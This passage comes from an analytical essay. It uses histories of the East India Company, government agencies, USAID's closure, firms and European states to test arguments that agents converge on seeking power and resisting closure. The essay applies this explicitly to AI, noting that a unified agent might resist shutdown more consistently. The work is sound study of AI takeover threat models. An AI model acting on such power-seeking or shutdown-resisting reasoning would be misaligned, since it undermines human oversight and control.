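Whether it also needed forts and armies was a matter of dispute from the beginning. Sir Thomas Roe, the English ambassador to the Mughal emperor from 1615 to 1619, advised the Company to seek profit "at sea, and in quiet trade". The main steps toward territorial power had different origins:

| Step | Who began it | Response in London | Value to the trade |
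|---|---|---|---|
| Trading post at Surat, 1613 | The Company, with Mughal permission | Supported it | Access to Indian cloth |
| Fort at Madras, 1640 | Local officers | Complained about the cost | Protection for staff and goods |
| War with the Mughal Empire, 1686 | The directors | Ordered it | None, since the Company lost |
| Overthrow of Bengal's ruler, 1757 | Local officers | Learned of it months later and accepted it | Secure trading privileges |
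| Right to Bengal's taxes, 1765 | Robert Clive | Welcomed the money but did not want to govern directly | Revenue to buy cloth |
| Conquests across India, 1798–1805 | Richard Wellesley, the governor-general | The directors objected to the cost | Little, and debts rose sharply |

The crisis in Bengal began partly because the Company's officers strengthened their defenses without permission and used the Company's tax exemptions for their private trade. The ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured their settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Clive brought troops from Madras and helped to retake it early the next year. Retaking it was enough to restart the trade, but Clive and his colleagues then conspired with Siraj's commanders and bankers to replace him. After the battle of Plassey in June 1757, the new ruler rewarded Clive personally with about £234,000.

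The directors sent Clive back to Bengal after other officers had started another war, largely over private trade. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which together had more people than Britain. Clive estimated the yearly revenue at 25 million rupees. He expected to spend 6 million on the army and administration, 4.2 million on the local ruler and 2.6 million on tribute to the emperor. That would leave 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million, which the Company could use to buy goods for export instead of shipping silver from Europe.

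The revenue therefore solved one of the trade's oldest problems, but it also served people with other aims. Officers found many more ways to get rich. In 1766 shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6 to 10 percent against the directors' wishes, and from 1767 the British government demanded £400,000 a year. These groups quarreled constantly about what the money should be used for, but each had a reason to want the Company to have it. They resemble the committee without vetoes at the fork.

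The surplus did not last. Military costs grew, a famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and by 1772 the Company was asking the government for a loan. Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but Wellesley later conquered more territory there. After he was replaced in 1805, the Company returned some territory to one of the rulers he had defeated but kept most of his gains.

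The Company's merchants in London sought power in India too, so its conquests were not simply the work of ambitious soldiers they failed to control. In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern argues that the Company governed people, raised taxes and ran courts in its settlements long before Plassey. The war of 1686 supports this view, since Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the directors at the time, openly wanted a large revenue and a lasting English dominion in India.

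Child's war was also the most deliberate of these attempts, and it failed so completely that the Company had to ask the emperor for pardon and pay a fine. Seventy years later the empire had broken up, and the Company had troops in India because it had been fighting the French. Officers with no plan from London then succeeded where the directors had failed. The Company's rise is good evidence that a divided organization can acquire great power and that such power can serve its members' conflicting aims. It is weaker evidence that the Company as a whole sought the power it got, because a few men in India made several of the decisive choices.

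### Similar moves and opposite ones

If power is useful for almost any purpose, organizations with very different purposes should seek it in similar ways, and to some extent they do. Trade unions stockpile money in strike funds, and universities do the same with endowments. Hospitals merge into chains, and community agencies share board members. Nienhüser cites a study of charities funded by the same umbrella organization. Those with the best connections to the local elite had more power over the funder, much as a supplier of scarce goods has power over a manufacturer.

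Some of these similarities have other causes. *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* notes that American government programs often require community agencies to coordinate to get funding. An agency that shares board members to meet this requirement is complying with its funder, not gaining control over it.

Many organizations also give up control over what they depend on. Davis and Cobb write that by the 1990s, layoffs, spin-offs and outsourcing had replaced growth and diversification as the dominant strategies of American companies. In 1996 the telephone company AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, partly because rival telephone companies disliked buying equipment from a competitor. AT&T's ownership was driving away customers, so giving up control fits instrumental reasoning but not a general urge to expand.

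Companies give up cash as well. The economist William Lazonick calculated that 449 large American companies spent 54 percent of their earnings from 2003 to 2012 on buying back their own shares, and another 37 percent on dividends. The money was still useful to the shareholders, but the companies did not hoard it. Many businesses never try to grow. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in 2011 that most new business owners in an American survey wanted a firm small enough to manage by themselves or with a few employees.

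The record only partly supports Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, because how much control organizations seek depends on how badly they need it and what it takes to get it. In 1670, a royal charter gave the Hudson's Bay Company a trade monopoly and legal title to a huge part of North America. For about a century, the company stayed mostly in posts along the coast and waited for Indigenous traders to bring it furs. It began to expand inland in earnest in 1774, after traders from Montreal had started to intercept the furs.

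## How organizations outlast their purposes and resist closure

The argument from organizations also includes the claim that they resist dissolution. Many do last a long time, but an organization can persist only because nobody has bothered to close it. It resists when someone acts to prevent a closure that would otherwise happen. Only resistance can count as power-seeking, because persistence may involve no choice at all.

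### Why closing an organization is hard

Closing an organization usually hurts a few people badly and helps many people slightly. If an agency gave $200 million a year to 2,000 local groups, closing it would cost each group an average of $100,000 a year and save each of 150 million taxpayers about $1.33. The groups and the agency's staff would write to their representatives, but hardly any taxpayers would. Politicians who created a program often defend it too. Paul Light, a professor of public service, says in Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) that attempts to merge programs bring out "the mothers and fathers in great distress".

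The rules also favor continuation. Abolishing an agency that Congress created by law takes another law. Opponents have to win in both chambers and get the president's signature, while defenders can save the agency by blocking the bill at any one of these steps. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk of termination was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, which leaves an agency's defenders with fewer chances to block a bill.

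Some legislatures have made closure the default. Under a 1977 law, most Texas state agencies expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them. It has renewed most of them, so a default of continuation cannot fully explain why agencies survive.

Closing an agency also costs money, because somebody has to settle its contracts, pay off its staff and answer lawsuits. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that agencies were less likely to end when the government's deficit was high, although that is when politicians talk most about saving money. The cost of closure may help to explain this. The paper also found that agencies were most likely to end about five years after they began.

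Business law also makes corporations durable. A modern corporation has no fixed lifespan unless its founders choose one, and it survives changes of ownership. In a 2003 article, "Locking In Capital", the legal scholar Margaret Blair argued that incorporation appealed to nineteenth-century businesspeople partly because it stopped investors from withdrawing their money.

Suppose ten partners invest in a mill. Under traditional partnership law, any of them could usually end the partnership and demand a share of its assets, and a dead partner's heirs could also claim a share. The others might have to sell the machines for a fraction of what they were worth in use. A shareholder who wants to leave a corporation can normally only sell the shares to someone else, so the corporation keeps its machines. One of Blair's examples is the sewing machine business that Isaac Singer and Edward Clark ran as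 a partnership until they incorporated it in 1863. Singer died in 1875, leaving more than twenty children by several women. His heirs fought over his will, but they could claim only his shares in the company and couldn't force it to divide up its factories.

Capital lock-in makes a company's survival less dependent on what its investors currently want. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors normally have to propose a dissolution before shareholders can vote on it. Founders choose lock-in because each wants to be sure that the others' money will stay, so a company can persist this way without resisting closure. But lock-in also leaves managers holding the cash that Jensen worried about, and they may well resist attempts to take it away.

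### When survival replaces the purpose

Some organizations continue after losing the purpose that justified them. Goal displacement occurs when an organization's survival or procedures replace its founding purpose.

The sociologist Robert Michels based *Political Parties* (1911) mainly on Germany's Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. The party campaigned for democracy, but Michels found that a small group of leaders ran it, and he thought this was unavoidable. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't make its decisions in mass meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn how to run the party, edit its newspapers, manage its money and set the agenda at its congresses, and before long the members can't easily do without them. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

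The leaders' position then affects what the party does. Many of them were former workers who would have had to find another living if the party collapsed. The German government had banned the party's organizations from 1878 to 1890 and might do so again. Michels concluded that the party had become cautious to protect itself, and that the organization had turned from a means into an end. In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, although the party had campaigned against war for years. The vote fits Michels's account, but many of the members also feared a Russian invasion.

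Michels probably overstated his case by calling it a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for office for decades and sitting leaders regularly lost.

An organization can also sacrifice part of its purpose to protect the rest. Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region, and private power companies fought it from the start. The TVA won allies by letting the region's agricultural colleges largely run its farm programs, which was Selznick's main example of cooptation. The colleges worked closely with the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Both groups defended the TVA in Washington, but the farm programs did little for tenants and Black farmers. The TVA also gave up a policy its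 allies disliked, buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but it kept its electricity program. The TVA's leaders wanted security for the sake of a goal they still had, so their behavior is closer to instrumental convergence than that of Michels's party officials.

Some organizations continue even after they achieve their purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and volunteers all over the United States collected money for it in the March of Dimes. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, and in 1955 a large trial showed that it worked. The foundation could have closed once enough people had received the vaccine. Instead it announced in 1958 that it would take on birth defects and arthritis, and it still exists under the name March of Dimes. The sociologist David Sills had found in *The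 Volunteers* (1957) that many of its members were already prepared to move on to another cause.

The chess robot would not switch to checkers to avoid being shut down. The foundation did change its goal, and kept its staff and volunteers, even though Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the convergent aims. A defender of the thesis could answer that the real goal was always broader, such as children's health. If so, a national network of fundraisers was clearly worth keeping. If not, the foundation probably changed its goal because the people who ran it wanted it to continue. In either case, the same network proved useful for very different goals.

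Finding a new purpose does not always save an organization. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) described how the Federal Energy Administration, which began as a temporary response to the 1973 Arab oil embargo, took up the permanent cause of energy independence. The article complained that an agency meant to be a militia had become "a standing army". In 1977 Congress abolished the agency and gave its work to the new Department of Energy.

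### How long organizations last

The best-known evidence that government agencies rarely close comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he listed 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85 percent) still existed in 1973, after a depression and a world war.

Lewis reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that 251 of the 426 agencies created from 1946 onward had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

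The two samples explain much of the difference. Kaufman began with agencies that existed in 1923, many of which had already survived their riskiest years. His method also missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis followed agencies from their creation and included independent and temporary bodies. He also defined termination broadly, counting an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and function, even if its staff carried on some of the work elsewhere.

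Looking only at the agencies that exist today can make closure seem rarer than it is. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, of which five last two years and five last fifty. After fifty years, about 10 short-lived agencies and 250 long-lived ones will exist at any given time. Nearly all the existing agencies are long-lived, although half of all those created close within two years.

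Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations disappear and found the highest average rate in the American federal government, with private firms second. This is surprising because private firms can go bankrupt, and Glor had expected them to have much shorter lives than government organizations.

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of companies disappeared within roughly ten years, and old companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones. But the study counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and 45 percent of the deaths were mergers and acquisitions. Only 8 percent were bankruptcies or liquidations. If those shares hold at every age, about 50 of every 100 listed companies will disappear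 within a decade, 23 through mergers or acquisitions and 4 through bankruptcy or liquidation. Some of the other 23 may also be failures, because the data often lack a clear reason for a company's disappearance.

International organizations also end more often than people tend to think. Dijkstra (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cites a dataset in which 200 of 534 organizations founded since 1815 have ended. In another count, 218 of 561 have ended, after an average of 23 years. Large ones are much less likely to end, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies just 21 that have died in two centuries.

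Many organizations that survive do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified international economic organizations by whether they still met and made progress toward their goals. About 52 percent were working, 10 percent were effectively dead, and 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which keep their offices open but achieve almost nothing. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, but turned to security in 1990 and became an effective peacekeeper. But a zombie can survive without a new purpose or anyone to fight for it, because its member governments may find it easier to ignore than to dissolve.

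States are the most powerful of these organizations, but their power seems to have done little to help them survive. *State Death* (Fazal) reports that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, a state died about every three years between 1816 and 1945. About half of those that died violently later came back, as Poland did in 1918.

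Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that the states most at risk lay between two rivals, and that a state's power had only a tenuous connection with its survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, added territories that function as states without diplomatic recognition. This greatly increased the number of state deaths, but strength still made no difference, and winning wars was not associated with longer survival. These findings count against the claim that states seek power because it keeps them alive. However, strong states may take bigger risks, which would hide some of the protection that strength gives. Violent state death has almost stopped since 1945, which Fazal attributes mainly to an international norm against conquest. Such a norm can protect a state that does nothing to defend itself.

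These figures become easier to compare as rough yearly risks:

| Organizations | What counts as an ending | Result | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies alive in 1923 (Kaufman) | Gone by 1973 | 27 of 175 | 0.3% |
| US agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | Closed, or changed beyond recognition | 251 of 426 | 4% |
| Listed companies, 1950–2009 (Daepp and colleagues) | Stopped reporting sales | Half gone in about ten years | 7% |
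| States, 1816–1945 (Fazal) | Lost control of foreign policy | One every three years | 0.5% |

The risk for Lewis's agencies is the 251 endings divided by the agencies' combined total of roughly 6,500 years in existence. The figure for states assumes that about 65 existed at a time, since Fazal says there were about a third as many as today. None of these numbers measures resistance. An organization might last because it fought off every attack, because nobody attacked it, or because competition had already removed the weaker ones.

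### The closure of USAID

Resistance is easiest to observe when someone powerful tries to close an organization. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had distributed American foreign aid since 1961 and employed more than 10,000 people. By Lewis's measures, it was in danger in January 2025. It had been created under a Democratic president and Congress, and now a new Republican president had majorities in both chambers. Lewis found that such a complete change in party control more than triples an agency's yearly risk of closure. However, USAID had survived the same combination in 2017.

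On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a review of all foreign aid, and the administration froze most of the spending. On February 3, Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting head of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), and its headquarters closed to staff. In March, Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of its programs. On July 1, 162 days after Trump took office, the State Department took over what remained.

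The law protected USAID less than it seemed to. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* notes that the agency is by statute an "independent establishment" but is also under the direct authority of the secretary of state. The Congressional Research Service reported during the shutdown that some members of Congress had introduced bills to abolish the agency, but the administration did not wait for one to pass.

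People tried to stop the closure from inside and outside. At the beginning of February, two senior security officials refused to give Elon Musk's cost-cutting team access to restricted systems, and the administration put them on leave. Unions, aid groups and contractors went to court:

- One judge stopped the administration from putting thousands of staff on leave, but lifted the order two weeks later.
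- Another ordered it to pay about $2 billion for work that aid groups and contractors had already done. In March the Supreme Court let that order stand.
- A third judge ruled that Musk's part in the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later.
- In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion of aid that Congress had approved.

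The lawsuits recovered some money and slowed the process but did not save the agency. Some of the litigation has continued since it closed. Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports that a federal judge in Washington dismissed three claims over the mass cancellations and let fifteen others proceed.

Congress protected the budget better than the organization. For 2026 the administration asked for a 41 percent cut in spending on diplomacy and aid, or 83 percent counting money it wanted to take back from earlier years. The act Congress passed cut spending by 3.5 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But the act moved most humanitarian money into a State Department account, according to *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* by USGLC, a coalition that supports foreign aid. Passing a budget also did not ensure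 that the money was spent. *Huge grab of power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that officials have largely refused to follow Congress's orders on aid.

By the spring of 2026 the administration was planning to use unspent aid money to pay for closing USAID. *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of 19.2 Billion USAID Funds* (Miolene, 2026) reports that seventeen Democratic senators called this an illegal impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money as Congress had directed. Their protest carried less weight because it came from only one party, and Republicans controlled both chambers. In Devex's *Costs of Closing Down USAID* (2026), a former official predicted that once the old projects closed, there would be "no bridge from the old USAID to whatever comes next".

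Much of USAID's work continues elsewhere. State Department OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026) found that the department held 1,504 former USAID awards in September 2025. The government had committed $51.5 billion to them and had already paid out about $41 billion. Two bureaus estimated that their aid work had grown about tenfold. Officials complained of too few staff, too little training and unfamiliar types of contract, and the department's added responsibility looked to them more like a burden than a gain.

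A few parts of USAID have also survived. Its inspector general still oversees foreign aid, as PubKGroup's *USAID OIG’s Semiannual Report to Congress* notes. In February, seven months after the State Department took over USAID's programs, an audit by USAID OIG (2026) recommended that the agency draw up a closeout checklist. On December 7, 2026, when the agency itself was long gone, a court blocked the administration from posting unredacted USAID emails that named employees and partners, according to Bouscaren (2026) in *Federal court blocks Trump administration's posting of unredacted 'USAID files'*.

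Other targets resisted in different ways. In March 2025, staff at the United States Institute of Peace, a small body founded by Congress, refused to let Musk's team into their building and called the police, who helped the team get in instead. A judge declared the takeover void in May, but an appeals court suspended the decision in June. The Department of Education fared better. It lost about half its staff in 2025 but still existed at the end of the year, because only Congress can abolish it and its supporters had enough votes in the Senate to block a bill.

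A historian who studied only surviving agencies could easily conclude that lobbying works, because most of them will have lobbied against cuts at some point. USAID's supporters also lobbied and sued, but the agency was closed. Testing whether resistance works would require comparing agencies that fought closure with agencies that did not, including those that no longer exist.

Most of the resistance to closing USAID came from people around the agency. The agency could not easily defend itself as an organization, because the official with the authority to act for it was helping to close it. Its defenders had different reasons for wanting to keep it going. Staff wanted their jobs, health charities wanted treatment for their patients, contractors wanted payment, and some senators wanted to protect Congress's control over spending. The East India Company's shareholders and officers likewise had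 their own reasons for wanting the company to have Bengal's taxes.

Several of these supporters, however, could get what they wanted without USAID. Contractors needed to be paid, but not necessarily by USAID. Farm-state Republicans proposed moving the agency's main food-aid program, which buys American crops, to the Department of Agriculture. Such shared support may last while an organization is growing but break down under attack, when the attacker can satisfy some of the supporters separately. A unified agent has no members to win over in this way, so it might resist closure more consistently than a divided organization.

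## Growth through competition, selection and chance

USAID's supporters tried to save it, but an organization can also become large and long-lived without anyone intending it, because its rivals fail or because it is lucky. If most power accumulates this way, the third step of the argument from organizations is wrong, because the usefulness of power would have little to do with anyone's choices.

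### Survivors that look like maximizers

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profits, although managers seldom know enough to do so. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argued that economists could make many of the same predictions without this assumption. Firms that keep losing money eventually close, while profitable firms stay open, whatever their managers intended. The surviving firms are therefore mostly profitable, and an observer may credit their managers with foresight they did not have.

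Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gas stations on only one road. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and they seem to have chosen wisely although they were lucky. If somebody moves the gas stations to another road, traffic will shift there too, although no traveler has changed course. Alchian also mentioned plants that "grow" toward the sunny side of a building because the leaves that get more light grow faster. Drexler uses nearly the same image when he calls the pursuits of economic entities tropisms.

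Selection can produce organizations that look eager for resources in the same way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 charities raise far more money than they need, perhaps because their founders enjoy fundraising events. If 2 percent of these charities and 7 percent of the others close each year, about 36 of the rich charities and 24 of the others will remain after fifty years. The rich charities' share of the total will have risen from 10 percent to 60 percent, even though no charity changed its behavior or raised money for the sake of power.

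But selection does not push firms all the way to maximum profit. Alchian argued that a firm needs only positive profits, which it can earn by being better than its actual competitors, and that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits". Econlib's short biography of him overstates this claim by crediting him with showing that surviving firms came close to maximizing profits. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. By the same reasoning, selection favors organizations with enough power to outlast their rivals, which may be much less power than they could get.

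Alchian thought that imitation shaped businesses along with luck. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and the copied practices become conventions, such as a standard markup. Managers might therefore choose to build up a large cash reserve because admired companies have one, without anyone at the company asking what it is for. The reserve would increase the company's power, but that would not be why they chose it.

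### Organizations that change little

Selection matters most when organizations cannot easily change. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded organizational ecology, which studies organizations the way biologists study populations. They thought expensive equipment, internal politics and precedent keep most organizations doing what they already do, so an industry changes mainly as old firms close and different ones open.

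In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favors this inertia. Customers and investors prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain that reliability and accountability require a structure that changes little over time, which organizations get by formalizing their goals and standardizing their work. Inertia also increases with age and size. Organizations that try to change their core features are more likely to fail, so rigid ones tend to survive.

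If Hannan and Freeman are right, the theorems on retargetable decision processes may apply poorly to the organizations that last longest. An old, rigid organization may keep doing what it has always done even if its members' goals change, and it may have accumulated a great deal of power only because its habits happened to work.

Inertia has limits, however. Hannan and Freeman counted stated goals among an organization's hardest features to change, yet the polio foundation changed its goals and kept its fundraising network. In their theory, inertia also depends on how quickly an organization adapts relative to its market. One that takes ten years to adapt is inert in a market that changes every two years, but not in one that changes every fifty.

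### War, taxes and the growth of states

Historians have often explained the growth of European states by competition too. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares early rulers to racketeers who sell protection, partly against dangers they create themselves. In simplified form, the sequence runs like this:

1. A lord defeats his rivals and comes to dominate a large territory.
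2. Further wars require soldiers, food and money, which he takes from the population.
3. To collect them, he has to remove or buy off local lords. He also needs tax offices, courts and police.
4. These make the next war easier to pay for.

The offices usually outlasted the war. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly notes that wartime increases generally set a new floor for taxes in peacetime. The size of an administration depended partly on how hard it was to raise the money. Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbors, so it built an immense bureaucracy. England managed with a relatively small bureaucracy because it could tax a flourishing trade.

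According to Tilly, rulers did not intend to create national states and usually did not foresee them. They wanted to beat their competitors and enjoy power in a secure or growing territory, and the permanent administration was a by-product. These rulers were seeking power, but a critic would call each king or lord a unified agent. Tilly also describes selection among states, claiming that before the twentieth century a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. He admitted that the essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name".

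The political scientist Scott Abramson tested the claim about selection in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), using maps of European states from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could raise taxes, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. The average size of a state rose from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790.

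Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This did not change when cannons and large armies made war more expensive. Abramson explains that a rich city could hire soldiers, and that fifteenth-century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. He concludes that trade and the growth of towns kept much of central Europe divided, while large states formed where there were few cities.

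Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, replied that the typical state is the wrong thing to measure, because hundreds of tiny principalities can hide the growth of a few great powers. By their calculation, the chance that two randomly chosen points in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790. They also matched border changes with 346 wars between states and found that small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime but less likely to in peacetime, partly because dynasties merged their lands through marriage and inheritance.

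The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Cederman and colleagues found little support for the "Darwinian" idea that conquest steadily eliminates unfit states, and the number of states in Abramson's data fell only from 263 to 215 over the three centuries. War enlarged some states without removing most of the others. Prussia grew mainly by war, whereas France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war.

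The details of these wars suggest that states grew through choice as well as selection. Cederman and colleagues found that large states, especially those that had already gained land by war, were more likely to start wars, and that the side that started a war tended to gain territory. Somebody had to decide to attack, and that decision is better evidence of power-seeking than the size of the resulting empire, though a single monarch often made it.

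The process could also reverse. The chance that two points shared a state peaked at about 37 percent during the Second World War and fell to 17 percent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues suggest that the decline came from nationalism and norms against conquest, neither of which Tilly's theory fully covers.

### From insecurity to dominance

Two theorists of international relations tried to explain why states would seek power whatever else they want. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that a state must survive to pursue any other goal, whether conquering the world or being left alone. This is instrumental convergence applied to states. As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz started from a world with no authority above states and assumed that they mainly want to survive. Waltz inferred that they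 would try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals. He thought seeking much more power would be unwise, because other states would combine against the strongest.

Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). As Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power*, Mearsheimer reasons that no state can know what margin of strength is safe, or predict what its rivals will be capable of in ten or twenty years. He concludes that for great powers "the best way to ensure their security is to achieve hegemony now". If the argument works, it gives an agent with quite modest aims a reason to seek dominance. Thorstad's example of the salary and the bank robbery suggests that most people lack such a reason.

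Whether a bid for dominance makes a state safer depends on the risks. Suppose a state that settles for a modest lead has a 0.5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year, roughly the historical rate before 1945. Its chance of lasting fifty years is then 78 percent. If a successful bid for dominance brings complete safety and a failed one brings destruction, the bid is worth making only if its chance of success is above 78 percent. If half of all failed bids left the state standing, as Napoleon's did France, 56 percent would be enough. A state surrounded by rivals is still unlikely to succeed that often. Uncertainty about the future makes a modest lead look less safe, but it also makes it harder to know whether a bid will succeed.

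Both theorists treat the state as one actor, but Waltz's argument depends less on that assumption. He allowed that governments may act irrationally, because those that do badly will either copy the successful ones or fall behind. This is Alchian's argument applied to states instead of firms, and it works without a unified state as long as failure has consequences. If strength does little to help states survive, as Fazal and Lemke found, selection can hardly favor strong states, and states would have to become strong mainly by copying others.

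Mearsheimer's argument applies only to actors that can weigh long-term consequences. According to E-International Relations, he assumes that states are rational and put survival above all other goals, because they must survive to pursue the others. A divided government could still reason this way, because its members need to agree only on the state's survival, not on a single set of goals. One party may want to spread a religion and another to protect trade, but if each needs the state for its goal, they can agree to strengthen it, just as the three board members would agree to accept a million dollars.

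Even that agreement can fail. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved. They had little reason to save it, because each would be more powerful at the head of an independent country. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?*, uses ideas from public choice to attack the assumptions about survival and rational leaders. Public choice theorists expect politicians, like Niskanen's officials, to pursue their own interests.

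### What luck alone can produce

Concentrated power can arise without competition, war or any organization having an advantage. In a simple model, many firms start out the same size, and each grows or shrinks at random every year. The yearly change in the logarithm of a firm's size has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so in about two years out of three the firm ends the year somewhere between 18 percent smaller and 22 percent larger. Large and small firms face the same odds, an assumption economists call Gibrat's law (*Power Laws in Economics and Finance*).

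If the changes are independent, their variances add up. One year contributes 0.2², or 0.04, so a hundred years contribute 4, and the standard deviation of log size is the square root of that, or 2. Sizes then follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of the total that belongs to the largest 1 percent of firms is

Share = Φ(σ − 2.33)

Here σ is the standard deviation of log size, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. Such a variable exceeds 2.33 only 1 percent of the time. After a hundred years, the share is Φ(−0.33), or about 37 percent.

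| Years | Standard deviation of log size | Share of the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 69% |

In this model, a firm has to be about 105 times as large as the median firm to be in the top 1 percent after a century. The model contains no reason for that firm's success, though a historian would probably find one, perhaps a brilliant or ruthless founder.

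Luck can also explain why some companies last a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A company's survival for a hundred years therefore shows little about its management unless one knows how many similar companies started at the same time.

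Real firms are very unequal in size. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found that among all tax-paying firms in the United States, the probability that a firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Firms with more than 5,000 employees should therefore be about a tenth as common as firms with more than 500. A working version, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf-Distributed*, reports about 5.5 million firms, including over 16,000 with more than 500 employees. If the rule held exactly for all of them, the largest 1 percent would employ about 71 percent of the workers, close to the figure for 200 years of random growth.

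Few firms last 200 years, but random growth can produce a similar pattern if small firms cannot shrink below some minimum size, or if new small firms keep replacing those that fail. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf* later used confidential census data and found that a lognormal distribution fits firm sizes better than Axtell's rule, and that a mixture of the lognormal with a different power law fits better still. Abramson found that the sizes of European states were roughly lognormal too.

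None of this proves that firms or states grew by luck. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006) compared a standard model of random growth with actual firms and found that the actual firms' sizes fluctuate quite differently from the model's. Deliberate competition could also have produced the pattern in the table above. If all firms competed as hard as they could to grow and were equally good at it, their yearly results might look just as random. We therefore cannot infer from concentration alone, or from a lognormal distribution, whether firms or states seek power.

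### Telling selection from choice

The histories of individual organizations are more informative than their sizes. Suppose 50 charities hold two months of reserves and another 50 hold ten, an average of six. Twenty years later the average is eight. This could be because only 15 of the poorer charities and 45 of the richer ones survived, with their reserves unchanged, or because all 100 survived and each added two months. The average is the same in both cases, but only in the second could charities have chosen to build up their reserves.

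Even when an organization changes, it may be copying others or following a habit rather than planning ahead. The timing of the change can help show whether it was planned, because selection, unlike people who reason about the future, cannot prepare an organization for a danger that has never harmed one like it. If a company builds up its reserves because its directors have read about a proposed law that has not yet hurt anybody, selection is a poor explanation. Imitation is also less likely if no other company has done the same.

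A second kind of evidence is how organizations respond when a form of power becomes less useful. Suppose a government guaranteed to cover any charity's losses, so that reserves no longer helped it survive. Directors who held reserves for safety would soon start spending them. If selection alone had produced the reserves, existing charities would keep them, and the average would fall only as new charities without reserves opened and survived. When American merger rules became stricter, existing firms switched from mergers to alliances, which looks more like choice than selection.

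Selection and choice can also work together. Competition may remove firms whose managers ignore power and leave those whose managers plan for it. Selection would then explain why these managers are in charge, but what the firms do next would follow from the managers' plans. This would be real power-seeking, even though nobody designed the population of firms to produce it.

### When selection could act on AI systems

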